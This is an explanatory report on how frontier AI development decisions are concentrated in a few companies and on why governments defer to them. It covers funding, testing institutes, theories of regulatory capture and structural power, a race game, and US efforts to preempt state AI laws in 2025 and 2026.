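# Government backing for AI development and corporate control over frontier AI decisions

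## Who makes the decisions about frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A handful of companies train them. The main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has several more, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Managers at these companies decide what models to train, how fast to train them, and on what terms others may use them.

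Governments have a large stake in decisions about frontier AI. They buy the models, count on them for economic growth and military advantage, and would have to deal with the consequences if a model helped someone make a weapon or shut down a power grid. People disagree about whether governments have backed the companies, deferred to them or overruled them, and the answer depends a good deal on the decision.

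### Six decisions between plan and release

Development decisions are those that must be made before customers can use the successor to a company's best model. They cover the new model's budget, the size of its training run, its safety tests, its use inside the company, its release, and the terms of access.

The first decision is the budget, which managers propose and the board approves. If the company's revenue does not cover it, investors decide whether to supply the rest. American, British and European officials have no say in the budget beyond what ordinary company, merger and securities law gives them.

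The company developing a model decides how much compute (chips and data centres) to devote to its training run, the weeks or months of computation in which the model learns from data. More compute generally produces a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission once training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the developer does not need permission to continue. No American or British statute requires permission either.

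Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for signs that it deceives its users. The AI Act requires testing for the most powerful models, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both laws leave the company to run the tests. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, objects that safety claims still rest entirely on "company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an overstatement, because a British government institute also tests models before their release. However, it does so only with the company's agreement, which no British statute requires the company to give.

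Outsiders know least about the fourth decision, which concerns using a model inside the company. A company can use a finished model to write code and help with research on the next model well before any customer sees it. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but nobody outside the company approves that use.

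The company decides when to release a model and whether to release it at all. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. Chinese law is stricter about release, requiring companies to put a public chatbot through a security assessment and register it before launch. In the EU, the Commission's strongest power applies after release, when it can demand that a developer restrict or recall a model.

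Access covers who may use the model and how, including its price, the forbidden uses, the countries where it is available, whether anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and whether government testers see it early. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. Every other foreign government had to rely on what Anthropic, the British or the Americans chose to share about a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release.

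In the United States and Britain, the company makes all six decisions by default. No statute gives them to anyone else, and in practice the company has the chips, the staff and the model weights. Governments can still use their general powers over exports, public purchasing and national security to pressure a company without taking over the decision.

### Why so few companies can take part

Cost largely determines who makes the decisions about frontier AI. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta each plan more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026. AI data centres are the main reason these budgets have grown so large, but the budgets also cover other buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, so none of them is the cost of a model.

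OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no search engine or online shop to fund them, and have relied on investors. According to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), the accounting firm's quarterly survey of venture capital, OpenAI raised $122 billion between January and March, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion. Together, they raised just over half of all venture capital invested worldwide that quarter. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). The three companies' rounds add up to $237 billion, about 42% of the $560.3 billion that KPMG (2026) reported worldwide for the half-year. That total includes investment in drug companies, rocket makers and all other venture-backed businesses, so the three companies' share of AI funding alone must have been higher.

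Anthropic's second-quarter round was more than 500 times the median for a mature start-up (Series D or later) in the first half of 2026, which KPMG put at $121.7 million. Venture investment fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, but KPMG found that large rounds were still concentrated in AI and its infrastructure. Some of the largest developers are also turning to the stock market. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion and then raised $75 billion in the largest share offering in history, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have filed confidentially for their own offerings.

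Developing frontier AI takes more than money, because the supply of advanced chips is limited. Nvidia designs most of them, and very few factories can make them. A data centre also needs land and a power connection, which can take years to get. Companies that order early and in bulk are supplied first. Several of those companies also rent compute to AI developers and own part of them. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI. A newcomer would therefore be seeking chips from companies that own part of its rivals.

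DeepSeek is the best evidence that the barrier is lower than all this suggests. The Chinese company was already one of the world's best-known developers when it raised its first funding round, in the second quarter of 2026. It raised $7.4 billion, about a ninth of Anthropic's round. Two other Chinese developers, StepFun and Moonshot AI, raised $2.5 billion and $2 billion. So a company can work near the frontier on much less than the American leaders spend. It still needs billions, which rules out universities and nearly all start-ups, and most governments have shown no interest in trying.

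### What governments have to check with

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is one of the largest public bodies for testing frontier models. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. According to DSIT, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In October 2026, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, announced a further £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

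The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, and by October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress allotted it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. But Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its current budget at $11.0 million and describe a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027.

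In June, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials raised reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been ordered to stop publishing test results. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story that called the center "tiny". The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by the news site The Information. Center officials had by then been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the AP story.

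Alphabet is a fair comparison for these budgets because it both trains frontier models and builds the data centres. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that exchange rate, the British institute's yearly budget of £66 million is about $89 million. Alphabet's capital spending in 2026, taken at a low figure of $100 billion, is roughly 1,100 times as much, so Alphabet spends the equivalent of the institute's yearly budget in less than eight hours. Alphabet's spending is also about 9,100 times the American center's $11.0 million, and will still be about 3,600 times the center's budget if Congress grants the whole increase.

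These ratios overstate the testers' handicap, because they do not need a developer's resources to examine its models. The British testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and The New York Times reports that they have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. Budgets still limit what a test can find. An AI agent with more computing time can try more lines of attack, so a low-budget test may understate what the model can do. The institute gave this warning about cyber risk in July, adding that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

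AI companies choose what information to share, and government funding can't buy what they withhold. The AI Security Institute describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged", while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be true if the companies talk freely about safeguards but keep their training methods secret.

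### Deference, capture and plain agreement

Concentration of decisions means that a few companies make the development decisions. It differs from monopoly, in which one seller faces no serious competition. Frontier AI has at least five American sellers and several Chinese ones. Customers can switch between them but have no say in whether any of them trains a more dangerous model next year. Breaking up Google would not change this much, because it would add one more private board making the same six decisions, possibly more hastily.

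Political will is a government's readiness to spend money, use its authority or risk its popularity for a policy, and it is judged by what the government does. Britain has spent money on its institute but has given it no regulatory power. The American record on funding is mixed. The budget that requested an extra $17.0 million for the testing center would also cut NIST's total funding from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding earmarked projects, according to Gates and Szakal.

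A government defers to a company when it lets the company make a decision that the government has, or could give itself, the power to make. A small country with no power over an American developer is therefore not deferring to it. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. A government can defer without being captured, because it knows too little or sincerely thinks companies will choose better. Capture can also produce strict rules, if they keep smaller rivals out.

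When a company and the government want the same thing, the outcome does not show whether either deferred to the other. If both want a model released by a certain date and it is, the government may have left the decision to the company, the company may have guessed what officials wanted and complied, or the two may have wanted the same thing independently. This makes the American case hard to interpret, because companies that build fast also advance the government's own aims. The testing center's focus areas, as NIST (2026) listed them in March, include the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and of American AI abroad.

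Open disagreement is better evidence of who decides, but it also misses some conflicts, because officials may drop a demand if they expect to lose, and a company may shelve a plan it expects officials to block. Five questions help with both problems.

1. Who wrote the terms? Officials sometimes adopt a company's wording because the company knows the technology better, so authorship alone settles little. It counts for more where earlier drafts show what each side wanted.
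2. Who can stop a training run or a release? A power to recall a model comes too late if the harm is quick or the weights are already public. A power to cancel a contract may hurt the company and leave the model on sale.
3. What does the government get to know, and when? Testing a finished model is much less than knowing about a training run before it starts.
4. What follows a breach? It may be a fine, a lost contract or nothing. Many promises in this field are voluntary commitments, which no authority can enforce as such, and the usual penalty for breaking one is embarrassment.
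5. Who gave way when government and company disagreed? This is the most telling of the five, but the answer is often a matter of degree. A company that delays a release by two weeks has conceded far less than one that withdraws the model.

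## Why a government might leave these decisions to companies

Researchers and politicians have offered four main explanations for why a government might defer to companies, but the outcome of a dispute doesn't show which ones apply. Companies may have captured the officials whose job is to regulate them. The government may need the companies' investment too much to risk losing it. It may fear that a rival country will pull ahead. Or it may believe, perhaps correctly, that companies understand the technology best and that flexible self-regulation will work better than law. Several of these explanations can apply to the same decision, and lobbyists have good reason to bring up jobs, China and technical complexity together.

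### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. For example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but each voter lost too little to bother fighting them, while the refiners gained a great deal. He reasoned that political parties need votes and resources, which an industry can help provide, so a politician who refused ten large industries would face campaigns from all of them to elect a more obliging successor.

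Stigler also argued that the oil industry had not requested cash because refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938. Texas and Louisiana let a truck that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railways, to 7,000. If frontier AI followed this pattern, the leading developers would be asking for licences that newcomers could not afford.

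Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A reassessment published fifty years later on the economics website ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test. Under it, the industry must have steered regulation its own way intentionally and repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

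1. Say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that an industry had a motive to capture a regulator, or benefited from its decisions, is not enough to show capture. Capture theorists often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss note that the letter is only a prediction by an interested observer and doesn't show that the commission did what he expected. They accept that their test for capture may miss some real cases, but they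 think false diagnoses are currently far more common.

Capture can also weaken regulation, an effect Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One of their examples is the preemption of state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that those laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Corrosive capture seems the more likely danger in frontier AI, because most development decisions are not subject to a binding rule that a company could use against its rivals. However, Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters have had a say. Their test is therefore hard to apply to a legislature that never regulated AI.

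They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. So proof that AI companies had influenced a safety law would not by itself be a reason to repeal it.

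If regulatory capture explains why a government leaves these decisions to companies, we would expect its policies to depend on which companies have access to officials. Drafts would change after companies meet officials, and well-connected companies would do better than their rivals. Officials would also side with those companies when doing so means giving up something the country wants.

### Structural power

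A government may give way to companies that never lobby it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). As Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, a government in a market economy cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. A reform that makes investment less attractive therefore leads to lost jobs and slower growth. Parties don't double the minimum wage overnight, even if many voters like the idea, because they expect employers to cut jobs and investors to leave.

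Nobody has to organise this punishment. Each company does what is profitable, and officials drop the policy because they expect the result. There may be no threat, meeting or donation for a journalist to find. In Lindblom's account, the market doesn't block every reform, and a government may accept the consequences if it wants the policy badly enough.

AI companies now plan investments large enough to matter to a national economy, so the argument about structural power plausibly applies to them. An American developer can put its next data centre in another country, or delay a product in Europe, more easily than it can move its staff, chips and headquarters out of the United States. Its structural power should therefore be stronger over the British government or the EU than over the US government, although a general cut in AI spending would hurt the American economy too. This is reasoning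 by analogy because, according to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*, most empirical studies of business power have examined governments' relations with finance, particularly in Britain and the United States.

Public attention may limit business influence. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studied the politics of corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributes to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, gives the main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, uses the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest,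 which were a dull technical matter until the energy company Enron collapsed and quiet influence stopped working. A decade later, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) reviewed newer research and concluded that business had changed but quiet politics seemed to have survived.

In Culpepper's account, managers have to lobby to influence government, whereas in Lindblom's, investors can do so just by not investing. Publicity is therefore a stronger check on business in Culpepper's account. A front-page scandal may defeat a lobbyist, but it doesn't make a company build a data centre where it expects to lose money.

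If structural power explains deference to companies, we would expect officials to soften policies before anyone lobbies them, especially where companies could easily invest elsewhere. We would also expect them to accommodate any large investor, even one that has given them no money and hired none of their former colleagues.

### Rivalry between states

A simple game shows how fear of a rival could discourage a government from slowing AI down. Two countries each decide whether to hold back on AI development or race, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both have given up some caution. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

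If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to hold back does not solve it unless something makes breaking the agreement worse for a country than keeping it.

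Now suppose that racing is dangerous, and let L be the expected loss from a race, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose also that a disaster would hurt both countries equally, even if only one raced. If the rival holds back, racing is now worth 4 − L and holding back is worth 3, so holding back is the better choice once L exceeds 1.

Holding back is still the wrong reply to a rival that races, because a country that holds back alone suffers the disaster anyway and also loses the lead. Against such a rival, racing yields 2 − L and holding back yields 1 − L, so racing is better by 1 however large L is.

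| What the countries do | Payoffs with no expected loss | Payoffs with a shared loss of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0.5 each |

With L above 1, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race. Which one a government should aim for depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. Compared with racing, holding back gains L − 1 if the rival also holds back and loses 1 if the rival races. It is better on average when p(L − 1) > 1 − p, or p > 1/L. The government has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back if L is 1.5, but only more than one-quarter sure if L is 4.

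These results depend on the disaster being shared. If the loss fell only on a country that raced, any L above 1 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, because 2 − L would be less than 1. Holding back would also be better if the second country to join the race added more than 1 to the expected loss. So two people can agree that racing is very dangerous and still disagree about whether their country should stop, if one thinks stopping would make a disaster much less likely and the other thinks it would only change which country was ahead when the disaster came.

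Unlike the players in the game, real governments choose repeatedly, can watch each other, and have many options between stopping and racing. The game also leaves out companies. A government that wanted to race could take over its developers and run them itself, so rivalry leads governments to defer to private companies only if officials believe those companies move faster when left alone.

If they do believe this, they should leave companies free to decide how fast to develop, and perhaps help them with permits and power. They should be much less accommodating when a company's plans would help the rival or obstruct the military, so lobbying over chip exports to China is a useful test of whether they believe it. Companies can also use the rivalry to argue their case. The best choice depends on p, so a company that convinces officials that China will never hold back gives them a reason to race,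 even if the company is wrong about China.

### The companies' knowledge

Leaving these decisions to companies may simply be good policy. A developer knows what data went into its model, how the model behaved during training, and what the next one can already do. Officials know much less, and they may need years to pass a law about models that companies replace within months. A government could reasonably let companies write and revise their own safety rules, and act only if those rules failed.

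*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly on the ground that special interests would try to capture it. AI companies might not be the main culprits, since AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many other groups, all of whom could press a regulator to protect them from competition. The paper adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulation that would keep out competitors.

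This is a fair reply to Stigler's argument that captured regulators shut out newcomers, but a weaker one to worries about corrosive capture, because a company that wants no rules doesn't need to lobby for barriers to entry.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also warns that hasty regulation invites capture, and describes how ignorance contributes to it. Lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology ask for help from experts, most of whom work for the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the answer. Relying on companies' knowledge can therefore be a sensible choice at first and still lead to capture, even if no one behaves dishonestly.

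If a government leaves these decisions to companies because it respects their knowledge, we would expect it to try to learn by demanding information and paying for its own testers, and to take back decisions as its staff become more competent. Britain's spending on the AI Security Institute fits this explanation better than the mixed American record on funding does.

### Evidence from AI policy

Most of this theory predates modern AI, and there has been little academic research on capture by AI companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, one of them a group interview, in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, four of them in the EU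 or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

The interviewers showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management, mainly withholding information about models, in 9. Officials' regard for technical experts and famous executives came up in 7, as did influence over the media. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, which agrees with Culpepper's emphasis on lobbying and deference. Election spending by AI companies has since become a much larger issue.

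Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Their interviewees also complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Officials' ignorance is a poor reason to defer to companies if the companies helped create it. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating military strategy with the military, which has all the statistics.

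Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not believe that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using policy to limit competition, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to give the clear account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss demand. These are the impressions of a small group that included nobody from the leading developers, and the interviews took place before the policy changes of 2025 and 2026.

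In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They drew on earlier research and on news reports that they discussed weekly for more than ten months.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to or from companies, or own shares in them |
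| Market influence | 4 | Dominant companies setting standards, or organising small firms against a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, governments adopting the industry's framing |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their own collection. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Before sampling, the team narrowed more than 24,000 search results by outlet, words in the title and relevance.

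Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of these mechanisms, 79 in their own collection and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 of the 100 articles contained none, and all 11 were from Reuters. The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of cases and misinterpreted them in 14%, and these percentages appear to be shares of articles. The cases involved antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the French summit in early 2025.

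They also recorded the arguments people used to justify such behaviour, and found at least one in 49 articles. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about "the AI race", came third. Competitiveness came fourth (12 articles), and in eight of those articles a government had adopted the industry's framing.

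This does not show that AI companies have captured most AI policy. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs and cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. News articles are also a selected sample, because reporters are more likely to write about conflict and wrongdoing than about uneventful meetings. The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, although the actual amount of lobbying was presumably the same.

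The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and left out a mechanism if either of them still found the evidence insufficient. The final list was therefore compiled more carefully than the initial agreement suggests, but another team might well have reached a total quite different from 249.

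What the researchers counted also differs from what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture. A company that breaks copyright law has done something wrong, but has not necessarily changed any regulation. A minister who repeats an industry argument may be captured, frightened of losing investment, worried about China, or persuaded. Structural power is especially hard to see in such data. After disagreeing about one article, the team decided to count economic coercion of a government only if a company made an explicit threat, and Lindblom's point was that companies seldom need to make one. The study is a useful catalogue of what companies and governments do, but its call for policymakers to treat capture as an "emergency" depends on a judgement about harm, which the count does not measure.

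### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations can lead to the same lenient policy, so the most informative cases are those where they should lead to different ones. If a company wants to sell to a rival state, for example, a government motivated by rivalry should refuse, while a captured one should agree after the company lobbies. But officials who agree after lobbying may have independently decided that the sale would keep the rival dependent on their country's technology. Earlier drafts, meeting records and civil servants' advice would help show whether officials changed their minds before or after the lobbying.

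A change in circumstances can be just as useful for showing why a government defers to companies. If the main reason is rivalry, a credible agreement with the rival to hold back should make the government stricter with its own companies. If officials defer because companies know more, they should become stricter when their own testers find a serious danger that a company had missed or hidden. A scandal should weaken companies whose influence depends on quiet lobbying. It should matter much less if officials fear losing investment. In that case, the better test is whether they become stricter once a company has built data centres it cannot easily move.

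Comparing countries also helps distinguish between these explanations. A government with no realistic chance of leading in AI has less reason to race, so if it defers to companies as much as the United States does, rivalry is probably not the main cause. Britain and the EU, which have announced plans to simplify or delay AI rules, are good places to look for structural power. But they also depend on American technology and have to consider American trade and security policy, so they may be making concessions to the US government as much as to any company.

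## US federal policy since 2025 and the attempt to override state laws

Most frontier developers are American companies, so the US government has more legal power over them than any other government. In 2025, the White House mostly chose not to use that power and tried to stop the states from using theirs, but Congress refused to support this effort. By December 2026, several members of Congress wanted the federal government to be able to block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of their bills.

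### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

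A company over the threshold had to report what it was training or planned to train, how it protected the work from theft and sabotage, and who held the finished weights. It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a few hours after becoming president. Officials lost the right to be told about a training run before it began and to see a company's own test results, though the order had never let them stop a run or a release. The American testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, kept the voluntary agreements it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, but these let the companies choose what to share.

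The loss was probably smaller in practice than on paper. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The reporting duty also relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for military supplies. Critics doubted that the law authorized such a duty, and a company might have won a court challenge to it.

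The revocation fits the definition of deference, since each company could now decide what to tell the federal government about a training run. But it is weak evidence of capture, because the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, months before the new administration asked companies what they wanted.

### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump told his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House's science office invited public comments until March 15, 2025, and received more than 10,000, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, with more than 90 recommended actions.

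| Subject | What companies asked for | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation with the government in return. | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted to keep training models on copyrighted work under fair use | Nothing |
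| Power and data centres | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wanted more power and faster permits. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts by 2027. | Faster permits and federal land for data centres, but no target in gigawatts |
| Testing | Anthropic wanted the government to get better at testing models for national security risks | The testing center should evaluate frontier models for these risks, in partnership with developers |
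| Chip exports | Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Google warned that existing rules burdened American cloud companies. | Stricter enforcement, and research into verifying where exported chips end up |
| Open models | Meta wanted support for models whose weights anyone can download | Support for these models |

The companies got much of what they wanted on data centres and less on the law. In a speech on the day of the plan's launch, Trump said that developers could not be expected to pay for every article a model learned from, but the plan did not propose copyright legislation to settle the matter. Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls, but that same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, and Anthropic objected publicly. The plan also told agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of ideological bias, which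 seems to have been the president's priority rather than the industry's.

A comparison like this can show that the companies did not simply dictate the plan, but it cannot show that a submission caused a match. With more than 10,000 comments, almost any policy would have matched somebody's request, and Trump had already announced in January that he wanted to remove barriers to AI development. Companies also write submissions to appeal to the administration. OpenAI, for example, presented many of its requests as ways to beat China, which the administration already wanted to do. Public submissions also leave out private meetings, so the companies could have had more or less influence than the table suggests.

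### The moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans went further than the plan later did by adding a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so frontier developers would have faced almost no outside oversight on safety for ten years unless Congress passed a separate law.

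Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, but Blackburn soon abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep it.

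The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed and it had no chance of passing. Still, hardly any senator was willing to go on record supporting it, although the White House and much of the technology industry wanted it. In December, supporters tried to attach an override to the annual defence bill and failed again.

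### The December 2025 order and Colorado

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The restriction applied to non-deployment funds, which are what a state has left after paying to build its network.

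A president can't repeal a state law by signing an order, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out four days later. The order therefore relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. To win a lawsuit, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states, conflicts with federal law, or is unlawful for some other reason. A conflict with federal law is hard to show because Congress has passed so little law on AI. States that lose broadband money can argue that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on that money.

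The administration also sought to override state laws through Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The commission argues that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to override state law.

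Federal pressure may have contributed to Colorado's decision to change its AI law before any court ruled on it. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the legislature replaced the act with a law that mainly requires companies to give people notice. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

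The federal government took a company's side in court, and Colorado weakened its law. The lawsuits may only have sped up changes that would have happened anyway, since Polis had voiced doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025. The law also dealt mostly with how people use AI, so the case is weak evidence of whether the task force could defeat a state law on training or releasing frontier models. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would get a ruling before Congress passed a law.

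### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws also included federal rules for developers. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

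The override would have applied to California's training data disclosure law and to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The draft also called for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits went well beyond what the White House was asking for, since the order Trump signed that same week called only for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

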